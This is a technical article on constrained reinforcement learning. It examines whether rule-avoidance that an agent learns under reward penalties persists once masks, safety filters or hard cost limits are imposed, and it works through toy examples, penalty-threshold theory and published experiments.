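# Whether behaviour learned under penalties persists when constraints are later made hard

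## The two training stages and what it means for behaviour to persist

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its situation (the state), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, or episodes, a training algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The total reward a policy collects in an episode is its return.

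Designers usually want an agent to do more than earn a high return. An industrial robot arm, for example, should place objects without damaging itself or injuring people nearby, but a reward for placing objects doesn't account for people's safety. Designers can subtract a penalty whenever the agent breaks a rule, so that training makes rule-breaking less likely. They can also make rule-breaking impossible, or reject any policy that breaks a rule. A project can use penalties while the agent learns and strict enforcement later. The switch is the point where the hard rule replaces the penalty, and the question is what happens to the learned avoidance then and afterwards.

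### Penalised and constrained objectives

Both remedies need a record of violations that is separate from the reward. This record is the cost, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define as a function that assigns a number to each pair of state and action. In the simplest case it is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in an episode and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. The penalised objective is then

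$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - w\,J_c(\pi),$$

where $w$ is the penalty weight. The constrained objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. An ordinary decision problem together with a cost and a limit makes up a constrained Markov decision process, the standard model in this field. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.)

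The two formulas pose different problems, although they look alike and many algorithms for the second one adjust $w$ during training, as a Lagrange multiplier, until the policy meets the limit. The penalised objective makes the rule a soft constraint, which the agent may break if it takes the penalty. Under a hard constraint, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position*, a solution that violates the requirement is inadmissible, however well it scores. They also object to fixed penalties on practical grounds, because lowering a penalty weight relaxes the rule as surely as raising a stated limit does, but is less visible and can pass for routine tuning.

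Penalties and hard limits can lead to very different behaviour. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) compares an agent under a hard budget of 40 interventions per episode with the same learner under a penalty of weight 0.1. The penalised agent used 82.6. The paper concludes that no fairly tuned weight would have kept the agent within the budget, but testing one weight isn't enough to support that. Some of the excess may also have arisen because the penalised agent, unlike the hard-budget agent, couldn't observe how much of the budget remained.

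In a toy example, an agent makes one choice per episode. It can take a forbidden shortcut worth 10, take a permitted detour worth 6, or stand still for 0, and each use of the shortcut has cost 1. Under the penalised objective with penalty weight $w$, the shortcut is worth $10 - w$, so what the agent learns depends on $w$. A cost limit of zero rules out the shortcut, and the best available return is 6. If the limit is raised to 0.1, the best admissible policy takes the shortcut in one episode out of ten and the detour in the rest, for an expected return of $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$.

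The usual cost limit is a hard limit only on the average cost. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object that a policy within such a limit can still, on rare occasions, fail catastrophically. They treat a categorical ban on failures as the limiting case in which the budget is zero. Wachi and colleagues also list stricter versions, which require the total cost, or the cost at every step, to stay below a threshold with probability one. "Hard" in a paper's title can mean any of these, so it is worth checking which one applies.

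### Four ways to make a constraint hard

A strict cost limit in training acts on the policy itself. The algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a standard example, searches for updates to the network that raise the reward while keeping expected costs within their limits. After training, nothing filters the policy's actions. So if the policy isn't trained further, a cost limit can classify it as admissible or not, but can't change it.

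A mask sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the rest. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions. The network produces a score for each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With four equal scores, each action gets 0.25. If the third action is forbidden, the mask replaces its score with a huge negative number before the softmax, and the probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. The score the network originally produced for the third action is unchanged.

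The same example shows how a mask affects learning. Suppose the agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the training signal for the four scores is 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, so the third action's score is pushed down along with those of the other actions the agent didn't take. With the mask, the signal is 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The signal for the forbidden third action is exactly zero, but its score may still drift because all the scores in a real network depend on shared parameters.

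Safety filters do a similar job where actions are continuous, such as the thrust of a spacecraft. They check each action the policy proposes and replace unsafe ones with safe ones. Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that always outputs a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged. To count as safe, an action must also lead to a state from which the system can remain safe indefinitely. Some filters substitute the safe action nearest to the proposal, while others hand control to a cautious backup controller.

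The last method is to end the episode at a violation. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the theoretical form, in which any violation brings a heavy penalty and sends the agent to a failure state that it cannot leave. Without the penalty, the only deterrent is the loss of future reward, which can be weak. In the toy example, ending the episode after the shortcut changes nothing, because the episode was over anyway. If the agent instead chooses five times in a row, an immediate shortcut earns 10 and five detours earn 30, but four detours followed by a shortcut earn 34, so the agent still gains by taking the shortcut at the end. The sign of the reward also matters. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained agents to balance a pendulum and stopped the episode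 when it tipped too far. They added a constant 5 to the reward at each step to keep most rewards positive, since an agent that mostly loses reward by continuing might learn to fail as fast as it can.

Cost limits and early endings therefore act only through training, by changing the policy. Masks and filters change the output immediately, but the policy adapts to them only if training continues while they are in place. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robot policies learn strategies that avoid needless overrides by their filter, and the framework depends on the same filter being present in deployment. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) note that a guarantee on the filtered action does not apply to the unfiltered policy. Their method trains the network towards the filter's corrected actions, and the network then drives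 a simulated racing car without the filter. Violations occurred in 1% of episodes, against 15% for plain imitation, which is a large improvement but not a guarantee of safety.

A few designs do not clearly separate the policy from the mechanism that enforces the constraint. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, build the filter into the policy as a final layer that maps the network's output to a safe action. It makes little sense to ask what this policy would do without the filter, because the network's output is not an action until the last layer has converted it. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, instead restrict the shape of the policy near the unsafe region and prove that it then satisfies the constraint in deterministic systems.

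### Three questions inside "does it persist?"

With a separable mask or filter the question does make sense, but it runs three things together.

One sense in which behaviour can persist is that the policy still proposes compliant actions. The raw violation rate measures this as how often the policy would violate the constraint if nothing stopped it. With a mask, an experimenter can read off the probability that the network gave to forbidden actions before masking. With a filter, the nearest equivalent is the intervention rate, the share of steps on which the filter has to change the proposed action. The two rates can differ because a filter of the kind that Hamilton and colleagues used steps in while a safe way out still exists, so it may intervene when no violation would have followed. The filter also steers the agent through different states from those it would reach alone. Measuring the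 raw violation rate accurately requires a test with the enforcement switched off, in a simulator if necessary.

Another is whether the policy still does its task once something blocks the violations. The measure is the return before and after the switch, counting only task reward. Return and violations need separate measurements because a policy can do well on one and badly on the other. On the smallest map of a strategy game, Huang and Ontañón's agents with a penalty of 1 per invalid action made no invalid selections but collected no reward, like an agent in the toy example that has learned to stand still. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent without a mask in a grid world with lava reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the constraint throughout training.

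The remaining question is whether the policy stays compliant if someone lifts the enforcement or if training moves on to other things. The measure is again the raw violation rate, taken later. Lifting a mask from a frozen policy doesn't change the network, so the raw rate just before predicts the rate just after, at least in the same states. Further training, however, can change the network. While a mask prevents violations, a penalty that only actual violations trigger never applies, so training no longer includes the pressure that created the avoidance.

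The violation rate under enforcement answers none of the three, although it is the number that researchers can report most easily. Take two policies for the toy example:

| | Shortcut | Detour | Stand still | Raw violation rate | Return without mask | Return with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 90% | 9.54 | 5.40 |
| Policy B | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0% | 5.40 | 5.40 |

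With the shortcut masked, both policies take the detour nine times in ten, have violation rates of zero, and earn equal returns. Policy B has learned to avoid the shortcut and policy A would take it as soon as it was unmasked, but this difference can't be observed while the mask is in place.

Oh and colleagues prove the same thing for filters in general. Under a perfect filter, the system stays safe for any sequence of policies that any learning algorithm produces. This includes a policy with random weights and one that always proposes the worst available action, so a zero violation rate in such a system is evidence about the filter, not the policy.

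In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) trained policies to heat and ventilate simulated buildings, with a comfort loss for rooms outside their comfort range. For one group of policies, a filter moved each action to the nearest one predicted to keep the room comfortable. At the first evaluation, after about 50,000 steps, these policies had a comfort loss about 150 times lower than policies that learned from penalties. Over the next three million steps, their total loss fell by a third and then climbed most of the way back, so the policies were still changing a good deal even though their comfort loss hardly moved.

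Testing agents with the enforcement removed is more informative. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources with a mask that blocked invalid actions, then tested them without it. On the largest map, the return fell from 40 to about 17, and the agents tried to command a nonexistent unit about 150 times per episode, in episodes of at most 200 steps. They had kept some competence at the task but had learned very little about which selections are invalid. These agents never went through a penalty stage, so the result applies only to training with a mask.

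Hamilton and colleagues come closest to testing the whole sequence. They trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each configuration, and tested every finished policy with and without its safety filter. They call an agent dependent on the filter if its return and success drop significantly when the filter is off. In a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, one group trained with a filter and no penalty docked successfully in 92% of tests with the filter and 34% without it. Agents trained on penalties alone behaved successfully with or without the filter, which is encouraging for persistence. However, the evaluation return includes the safety penalties, so a drop could reflect worse docking, more violations or both. They also left the effect of penalty size to future work. Finally, they froze the penalty-trained policies before adding the filter, so the experiment covers the penalty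 stage, the switch and the test without enforcement, but no training after the switch.

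## How the penalty weight decides whether a policy complies

A later hard constraint can preserve learned avoidance only if the penalty was large enough to produce it. In the toy example, the penalised shortcut is worth $10 - w$ and the detour 6, so the detour is the better choice only if $w$ exceeds 4. With a penalty weight of 3, the shortcut is still worth 7, and an agent that learns its task well will take it every time despite the penalty. If a mask then blocks the shortcut, the agent has no learned avoidance to carry over.

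The threshold depends on the reward. If the shortcut's value later rises to 20, the threshold becomes 14, and a weight of 5 is no longer enough because it leaves the shortcut worth 15. A frozen policy would keep taking the detour, but further training under the old penalty would teach the agent to break the rule.

Above the threshold, a larger weight doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change how fast training gets there. Suppose the agent chooses only between the shortcut, with probability $p$, and the detour. Its expected penalised return is

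$$6 + (4 - w)\,p,$$

and the training signal on the difference between the two scores is $(4 - w)\,p(1-p)$. At a weight of 4.1 the push away from the shortcut is a tenth as strong as at 5, so training needs about ten times as many updates to reach the same violation rate. A short run with a barely sufficient weight can therefore leave a policy that still breaks the rule often, even though the optimal policy never would.

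The number 4 is also the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem, which is the rate at which the best return rises as the cost limit loosens. If the limit lets the agent take the shortcut with probability up to $d$, the best return is $6 + 4d$, which rises by 4 per unit of $d$. Algorithms that adjust a multiplier during training are in effect searching for this value.

### When a finite weight is enough

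The link between the threshold and the Lagrange multiplier holds well beyond the toy example. A penalty is exact if, above some finite weight, the penalised problem and the constrained problem have the same solutions. The standard form charges only for the excess over the cost limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - w \max\{0,\; J_c(\pi) - d\}.$$

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024) state the result for reinforcement learning in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*. Each constraint has its own Lagrange multiplier, and once the weight exceeds the largest of these, any policy that globally maximises this objective also solves the constrained problem. With a limit of zero, the excess is the total cost, which is why the plain penalty was enough to rule out the shortcut.

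*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a version that requires a concave objective, a convex constraint, at least one solution that strictly satisfies the constraint, and a weight greater than the multiplier. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also allows the weight to equal the multiplier, but the toy example contradicts this. With a cost limit of 0.25 and a weight of exactly 4, an agent that always takes the shortcut scores $10 - 4 \times 0.75 = 7$, the same as the best admissible policy.

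The "room to spare" condition fails for an outright ban, since no policy can commit fewer than zero violations. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, supply a separate argument for systems that must never enter certain failure states. They start from the observation that a system can be doomed before it fails, like a car moving too fast to stop before a wall. They assume deterministic dynamics and a longest possible time $T$ between becoming doomed and failing. There is then a finite penalty $p^*$ for failure above which every optimal controller stays safe wherever that is possible, and is also the best of the safe controllers. For a system that moves in discrete steps, a sufficient value is

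$$p^* = \left[ R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min} \right]\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. $R_U$ is the highest reward per step available to a doomed system, so the first term bounds what it can collect before it fails. The second term compares the highest reward for a step that leaves the safe region with the lowest reward for a step that stays inside. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any safe state when the controller behaves safely. The division by $\gamma^T$ compensates for the agent's discounting of the penalty, which comes late.

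That last factor can make the threshold very large. In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the edge instead, it earns 1 per unit of time while it falls, and then it breaks. With the settings they plot, the penalty for breaking must exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time. Their formula gives about 39 for a fall of three units and 295 for five. They conclude that designers should penalise the earliest sign of an unavoidable failure, because a penalty that arrives sooner can be smaller.

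The required penalty depends just as much on the design of the task reward. Massiani and colleagues also simulate a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward is for reaching the target orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. When the satellite is instead rewarded for being near the right altitude at any speed, the required penalty is 111, because it can collect reward on its way to a failure. With a reward that decreases with speed and thrust, the required penalty is 136. No reward in these examples exceeds 2 in magnitude, so even a penalty ten times the largest reward would be far too small in the last two cases.

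Few designers know the inputs to such a formula in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a similar bound from the range of the rewards, the discount factor and a horizon. *ROSARL* (2023) is more practical because its agent estimates a sufficient penalty as it learns, using the rewards and values it has encountered so far.

The threshold is higher still when violations happen by chance. If the shortcut leads to a recorded violation only once in a hundred uses, the weight must exceed 400 instead of 4. The sufficient weight in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also has a minimum probability in its denominator. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models an AI agent and a human who can oversee it at a cost, needs an explicit assumption that every unsafe policy violates the rule with probability at least $\eta$.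 The penalty must then exceed the largest oversight cost per step divided by $(1-\gamma)\eta$. If the costs add up to 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\eta$ is 1%, the bound is 10,000. Without a minimum probability, there may be no sufficient penalty. A driver who can choose any speed can make the risk as small as they like, and for any finite penalty some small risk may still be worth taking.

Whether a policy complies also depends on how the penalty is measured. In *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration*, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) consider a penalty that grows with the distance outside the permitted region and the time spent there. As the weight grows, the best achievable value approaches that of the constrained problem, but at any finite weight the system may still leave the region. Short, shallow excursions incur very small penalties, whereas Massiani and colleagues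 penalise every failure equally.

All these theorems describe optimal policies, but a trained neural network is rarely optimal. Changing a network to lower its value estimate in one state also changes its estimates elsewhere, so the separation between safe and unsafe states no longer holds. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

### The price of a very large weight

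A larger penalty does not harm the optimum, but Massiani and colleagues advise against a huge one because it can lead to poor exploration and an ill-conditioned problem. In an ill-conditioned problem, the objective is far steeper in some directions than in others, so steps small enough for the steep directions make almost no progress in the rest. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large weights can amplify the variance of the training signal and make policies overly conservative.

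Both effects show up in the toy example. If the agent takes the shortcut in 1% of episodes, the standard deviation of its penalised return is about 0.1 at a weight of 5 and about 99 at a weight of 1,000. At the higher weight, the returns from a small batch of episodes depend mostly on whether the batch happens to include a violation, and this noise hides the difference between a good detour and a slightly better one.

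Now suppose the agent's control is imperfect and 1% of its attempts at the detour end up on the shortcut. An attempt is worth $0.99 \times 6 + 0.01 \times (10 - w)$ on average, which falls below zero once $w$ exceeds 604. Beyond that weight, the agent does best by standing still. This policy would satisfy any hard constraint imposed later but would earn no reward under it.

On five simulated robot tasks, *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) found that penalty weights of 0.1 or less often led to higher reward and more violation, while weights of 1, 10 and 100 usually led to lower reward and less violation. No single weight suited every task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and looked for the largest that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level. In CarGoal, a task in which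 a simulated car drives to goals, even a weight of 0.3 reduced the return too far.

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports a more encouraging result, with a fixed weight of 5 working across its tasks. But its method penalises only costs above a threshold, and the penalty is the first of two stages, so the policy doesn't depend on the weight alone. None of the three studies then tests its penalised policies under a hard constraint.

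### Cost limits that no fixed weight can hit

When the rule allows some violations, a fixed weight on the total cost can fail whatever its value. If the cost limit in the toy example is 0.25, the best admissible policy takes the shortcut a quarter of the time and returns 7. The penalised objective is still $6 + (4-w)p$, which is linear in $p$. Its maximum is therefore at $p = 1$ for any weight below 4, which gives a cost four times the limit, and at $p = 0$ for any weight above 4, which gives a return 1 lower than the best admissible policy's. At exactly 4, every value of $p$ scores 6, so the objective does not favour 0.25.

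Massiani and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that penalties are ill-suited to problems with a permitted level of risk. The right behaviour in their example is to take the risky action one time in ten. This is optimal only when the penalty is 10, but at that penalty every other frequency is optimal too, so a learning algorithm could settle on any of them, including failing every time.

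A similar jump appears in practice. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used recorded data to train policies to fly a simulated drone in a circle, with costs scaled so that 1 is exactly at the limit. Under one of the cost limits, five fixed penalty weights gave costs of 18.18, 16.52, 2.47, 0.00 and 0.00. Each weight either left the policy well over the limit or removed the cost completely, and the zero-cost policies tended to sacrifice reward. A finer grid of weights might have found a policy with a cost in between, since real trade-offs are seldom exactly linear.

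In a two-stage project, the penalty stage may therefore produce a policy far above or below the later limit. A policy at $p = 0$ satisfies a limit of 0.25 and so would pass a compliance test, but it would still have to learn to use the shortcut more often to reach the best return.

### What different penalties do near the limit

Penalising only the excess over the limit solves the problem in the toy example. The objective becomes $6 + 4p - w\max\{0, p - 0.25\}$, which, for any weight above 4, rises until $p = 0.25$ and falls after that. However, the excess depends on the policy's average cost over many episodes, so no fixed deduction from the reward for a single action can reproduce this penalty. The algorithm has to estimate the policy's expected cost and apply the penalty only when the estimate exceeds the limit.

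Other penalty shapes lead to different behaviour around the limit. The table gives the value of $p$ that each produces in the toy example when the limit is 0.25. Here $t$ is the strength of the barrier, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the permeable penalty bends.

| Penalty | Behaviour near the limit | Selected $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in total cost | Same slope on both sides | 1 if $w<4$, 0 if $w>4$ |
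| Linear in the excess | Zero below the limit, constant slope above | 0.25 if $w>4$ |
| Quadratic in the excess | Zero below, almost flat just above | $0.25 + 2/w$ |
| Logarithmic barrier | Grows without bound as $p$ approaches the limit from below | $0.25 - t/4$ |
| Permeable barrier | Starts below the limit and bends smoothly | $0.25 + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{4}{w-4}$ if $w>4$ |

(The last three formulas apply while they give a value between 0 and 1.)

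The linear and quadratic charges on the excess are both exterior penalties, meaning they apply only outside the permitted region. The quadratic one always leaves a small violation because its slope falls to zero at the limit. At a weight of 100, the agent still takes the shortcut 27% of the time. According to *CSPO*, smooth penalties like this one generally need an infinite weight to be exact. Gao and colleagues accordingly prove convergence for them only as the weight grows without bound.

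Far from the limit, the quadratic penalty pushes harder than a linear penalty of the same weight, because its slope is twice the excess and so is steeper once the excess passes one half. Gao and colleagues therefore use the linear form near the limit, the quadratic form far away and an equal mixture in between. In a navigation task, the combination outperformed either form alone. Their implementation also smooths out the kink at the limit to give the algorithm a usable training signal there, but the guarantee for a finite weight applies to the unsmoothed penalty.

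A logarithmic barrier should keep a compliant policy compliant, though with some caution near the limit. But the logarithm is undefined for a policy that already violates the constraint, as untrained policies often do. Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2024), in *P2BPO*, tested a barrier method on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, and its final policies exceeded the limit on seven of them. Gao and colleagues also found that the barrier worked poorly when the initial policy broke the constraint.

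Dey and colleagues propose the permeable barrier as a compromise. In their example, an agent crosses a grid to collect a treasure and may step on at most two hazardous squares. An ordinary exterior penalty applies only to routes with three or more hazards. The permeable barrier also applies a small penalty to the route with exactly two, so the penalty starts before the agent breaks the rule. On a task in which a car drives in a circle, the barrier method earned a reward of 1,276 at a cost of 41, the linear exterior penalty earned 527 at a cost of 17, and the permeable barrier earned 1,275 at a cost of 25.

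The bend of the permeable penalty, set by $\beta$, needs tuning. On a task with a running humanoid, a $\beta$ of 1 made the policy conservative and its cost oscillate, while a $\beta$ of 100 made the cost fluctuate around the limit. A value of 10 worked best. Dey and colleagues also prove a bound of $m\ln 2/\beta$, where $m$ is the number of constraints, on the gap between the penalised and constrained optima. But the bound only caps how far the penalised optimum can fall below the constrained one, and doesn't show that the policy meets the limit. In the toy example, a permeable penalty with a weight below 4 satisfies the same kind of bound even though the agent takes the shortcut every time.

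Both teams tested their own methods with three random seeds per task, so the rankings are somewhat uncertain. The results still suggest that two policies can finish a penalty stage with similar rewards while one stays within the limit and the other exceeds it, depending on the shape of the penalty.

### The case for constraints, and what it concedes

Ramirez and colleagues argue that when a requirement is non-negotiable, designers should solve the constrained problem directly, partly because there may be no fixed weight that gives the right answer. In their example, they minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the solution is $x = \pi/6$. If the constraint is replaced by a penalty $c \sin x$, every weight $c$ below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which violates the constraint, and every weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which is needlessly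 strict. At a weight of 1, these two answers tie. This is worse than the shortcut example, where the correct policy was among those tied at weight 4. Setting the weight to the Lagrange multiplier, about 0.58, doesn't help either, because the problem isn't convex.

They also object to the amount of tuning required. A systematic search took seven full training runs to find an acceptable weight for a network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. In another experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they instead let the weight adjust itself as a Lagrange multiplier, 15 of 20 settings for the speed of adjustment met the target. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the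 fixed weight that came closest.

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a working weight between 1 and 2.15. The experiment is therefore evidence that fixed weights take a lot of work to tune, but it doesn't show that they cannot work. It also involves no actions or exploration, so it gives little evidence of how hard the same tuning would be for an agent.

Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty is often the better choice for something that designers merely want to discourage. They also acknowledge that penalties fit into ordinary training software and that moderate tuning often produces an acceptable result. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and the simplest Lagrangian method fails on the cosine example unless the designer adds damping. A model may also satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data, but Ramirez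 and colleagues reply that fixed penalties don't remove this difficulty.

Their critique is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It does not cover classical penalties on the excess, such as the linear form that Gao and colleagues use near the limit. It also does not rule out a fixed penalty as a first stage, as long as the later stage states and enforces the actual limit.

### Compliant in training, not in testing

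An early experiment by Tabas and Zhang shows why compliance at the end of a penalty stage needs a separate test. They simulated a small power grid with three generators, three loads and three controllable sources, such as batteries. The policy controlled these sources to keep the grid stable while the loads varied at random. The angle of each generator's rotor was not supposed to deviate by more than 0.1 radians. They trained the comparison policy with a penalty proportional to the total violation and tuned the penalty's weight by hand. Training lasted 200 episodes of 100 steps, each covering 0.05 seconds.

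Tabas and Zhang's penalised policy exceeded the limit early in training but stayed within it by the end, so anyone looking only at the training curve would have concluded that the penalty weight was high enough. In a test with new disturbances, that policy exceeded the limit again, while their other policy, which had a safety filter built into its last layer, stayed within it.

They suggest that training covered only a limited range of disturbances, and that a nonlinear network isn't guaranteed to comply under others. A slightly low weight could produce a similar result, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't compare weights. The evidence consists of example trajectories, without a violation rate over many tests. It covers the penalty stage and a test without enforcement, but not a switch to hard constraints. It is still a reason to measure the raw violation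 rate on fresh disturbances just before a switch. Otherwise, later violations could look like a loss of learned avoidance when the policy had never learned to comply in those conditions.

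## Blocking forbidden actions in a policy trained with penalties

Replacing a penalty with a mask at first changes only how the agent turns the network's scores into an action. The agent's performance right after the switch therefore depends on what it learned under penalties about the actions still allowed.

Suppose that in the shortcut example a weakly penalised policy gives the shortcut a score of 5.28, the detour 1.10 and standing still 0. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, which gives about 196, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their total of 200 gives probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. A mask on the shortcut turns its 196 into 0 and shrinks the total to 4, so the agent now takes the detour with probability 0.75 and stands still with probability 0.25.

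In general, a permitted action $a$ in state $s$ gets the masked probability

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b\ \text{permitted}} \pi(b \mid s)}.$$

The division leaves the ratio between the probabilities of any two permitted actions unchanged. The weakly penalised policy was three times as likely to take the detour as to stand still, although it rarely did either. Under the mask, that ratio alone determines what the agent does. The table compares this policy with a strongly penalised one.

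| Policy | Shortcut | Detour | Stand still | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty, no mask | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 9.89 |
| Weak penalty, mask | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4.50 |
| Strong penalty, no mask | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 6.02 |
| Strong penalty, mask | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.94 |

When forbidden actions are blocked, the strongly penalised policy loses almost none of its return, while the weakly penalised policy loses more than half. Part of the loss occurs because the agent chooses its actions at random. An agent that always took its most probable permitted action would choose the detour under either policy and earn 6. But if the weakly penalised policy had ranked standing still above the detour, that agent would earn nothing.

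The weak policy has learned little about the permitted actions because it rarely tries them. On average, training changes an action's score in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage, which is the action's value minus the policy's average value. With a penalty weight of 3, the weak policy's average value is 6.95, so the score updates for the detour and for standing still are $0.015 \times (-0.95)$ and $0.005 \times (-6.95)$. The gap between the two scores grows by about 0.02 per unit of step size. Under the mask, the gap grows by 2.25, about 110 times as fast. A weakly penalised policy may therefore recover quickly if its designers keep training it.

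A mask applied after the softmax can fail if the policy puts nearly all its probability on a forbidden action. In exact arithmetic a softmax never gives a probability of zero, but a computer rounds very small numbers to zero, and if every permitted action has probability zero, the mask has nothing to rescale. *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020) reports such a failure in an agent with a hard mask. The agent quickly reached high rewards, but its training collapsed after about 1.5 million steps, when the network put all its probability on an invalid move. A softer form of the mask worked better than any other approach in the study. Applying a hard mask to the scores before the softmax should also avoid the problem, because the scores of the permitted actions still differ.

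### Training with the mask in place

Huang and Ontañón prove that the usual training formula gives a correct gradient for the masked policy. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training lowers the score of a permitted action that turns out badly, but not that of a masked action, whose own score gets no gradient. The raw score of a poor permitted action can therefore fall further behind that of a masked one. This gap has no effect until someone removes the mask.

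The gradient is correct only if the mask is used both to choose the action and in the training formula. Huang and Ontañón also tried a "naive" version that leaves the mask out of the formula, so the gradient is computed as if the agent had chosen from all the actions. Agents trained this way still did well in a resource-gathering game, and on the smallest map they learned to fetch extra resources from the far side. But their policy changed much more from one update to the next than it did with the mask in both places. On the largest map, they needed 49% of the training run to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for agents trained with both.

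Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, relate masks to penalties through a limit. In their model, an action outside the permitted set incurs a fixed penalty and ends the episode. As the penalty grows without bound, the optimal policy gives forbidden actions zero probability, just as a mask would. (In the shortcut example, any weight above the threshold is already enough for that.)

This equivalence holds only for optimal policies. During training, a larger penalty produces a stronger gradient away from a forbidden action, whereas a mask removes that gradient. Training also never reduces a softmax policy's probability of a forbidden action to exactly zero, so a small chance of violation remains under any finite penalty. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, language models choose chess moves from a list in the prompt and receive a fixed penalty for moves outside it. Nothing blocks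 those moves, so the constraint is soft, despite "masking" in the method's name.

### Penalties and masks in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón's main experiment shows that agents trained with penalties can turn out very differently from agents trained with masks. The agents played µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, and earned a reward of 1 for harvesting a resource and another 1 for returning it to base.

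Each action had eight parts, such as which unit to command, what it should do and in which direction. Usually only two units could take a command, so a randomly chosen map square held one of them 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map and about 0.3% on a 24×24 map. The mask covered only the choices of which unit to command and which unit to attack, so agents could still make other invalid choices. Each run lasted 500,000 steps, and the returns below are averages over four random seeds.

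| Training | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no mask | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 0.01 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 0.1 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Mask | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Mask, tested without it | 33.53 | 25.93 | 17.32 | 17.37 |

In all but one setting, the penalties taught agents to avoid commanding nonexistent units, which they tried at most 0.02 times per episode on average. The exception was the penalty of 1 on the largest map, where the average was about 50. Episodes last at most 200 steps, so one run in four making this mistake at nearly every step would explain that figure.

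But on the three larger maps, the penalised agents learned almost nothing about gathering resources. Huang and Ontañón attribute this to poor exploration and say that penalised agents sometimes struggle to find even a first reward. Their measurements only partly support this explanation. Penalised agents took longer than masked ones to find a first reward, but on average they found it within the first 3.5% of training.

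On the larger maps, agents trained with a mask did far better than any penalised agent, even after the mask was removed. But on the smallest map, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 earned the full return of 40, while the agents whose mask was removed earned 33.5.

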